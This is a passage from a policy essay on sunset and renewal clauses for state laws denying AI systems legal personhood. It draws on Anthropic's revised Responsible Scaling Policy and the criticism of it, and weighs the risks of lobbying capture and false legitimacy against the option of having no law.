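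Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gives another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. If staff had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required a pause or slowdown that could have badly damaged the company. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed them, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgements. Reviewers of a human-primacy rule could face similar pressure if their findings ended the rule automatically, so this is another reason for a finding to lead only to a vote.

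Karnofsky also points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but accepts that the company gave the impression of a firmer promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. An earlier version of the policy had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is now willing to reach such a threshold first. He still thinks it was better to abandon the commitment openly than to break it quietly later. Williams and Freund agree that honesty was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not keep, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

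The new policy kept some narrower promises. Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead and could not make a strong argument that the risk was contained, or if all its close competitors had stronger protections. But the company's own board approves any change to the policy, and Anthropic lists three further versions between April and May 2026.

Anthropic has since voluntarily delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company will also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei (2026) still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

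The effect may be small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, or slightly more. The 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept applying the wait. So a company can be cautious without a binding promise, but the company decides how cautious to be.

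Anthropic's decision supports the objection up to a point, since the company withdrew its promise before the promise had ever forced a pause. But the promise covered the company's own conduct, and the company could change it at any time without an outside vote. Under the specimen clause, a legislature restricts others, and a scheduled change follows a public report and a recorded vote. Idaho also doesn't fall behind other states by denying personhood to AI systems. Anthropic's situation is much more like that of a single country that bans superintelligence, because the country's rivals could keep building. The choice of end date wouldn't solve that problem without an agreement between countries.

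A later majority can repeal even a law with no end date, so in one sense any such law is a renewable commitment. A law with the specimen clause is a weaker commitment, because it also ends if nobody acts. People who want the strongest possible commitment should therefore oppose the clause and seek a constitutional amendment.

### Capture, false legitimacy and the case for no law

Repeated renewals could also help lobbyists plan their campaigns. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* warns that political polarisation would make it harder to evaluate AI systems for moral interests. Regular campaigns over the systems' legal status could create that polarisation. But lobbyists can seek an exemption from a permanent law in any year, perhaps when few people are watching, whereas a known renewal date gives journalists and the law's defenders time to prepare too. This advantage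 is smaller for exclusion laws, because few organised groups would be ready to oppose the companies. Ten-year terms after the first renewal would at least limit the number of campaigns.

A subtler problem is that routine renewals could make a law look better supported than it is. If a legislature renewed an exclusion law three times by 94 votes to 2, officials could say that it had considered the question three times, even if hardly anyone had read the reports. Under Part 4, courts must not treat renewal as approval of a particular reading, but the public could still take it as a sign of support. The panel's list of findings would help a little, because critics could compare it with the evidence and show where legislators had ignored it. A permanent law can also make the question look settled when it isn't, and it would produce no report for critics to cite.

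It would be simpler to have no exclusion law and rely on the narrower bans that AI Frontiers favours. A state that did this would not need a panel, a renewal vote or a bridging period. For a state without an exclusion law, this is a better option than the specimen clause if its legislators are willing to leave the general question to the courts.

Many are not, as the Oklahoma House vote showed. In such a state, the realistic choice may be between a permanent bar and a temporary one. *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance* similarly suggests that people who want an absolute ban on creating digital minds might accept a provisional one if the alternative were no rule. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee already have exclusion laws, so their legislators would have to repeal them to reach the simpler position. Adding an end date might be easier, because supporters would keep the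 bar for at least six more years.
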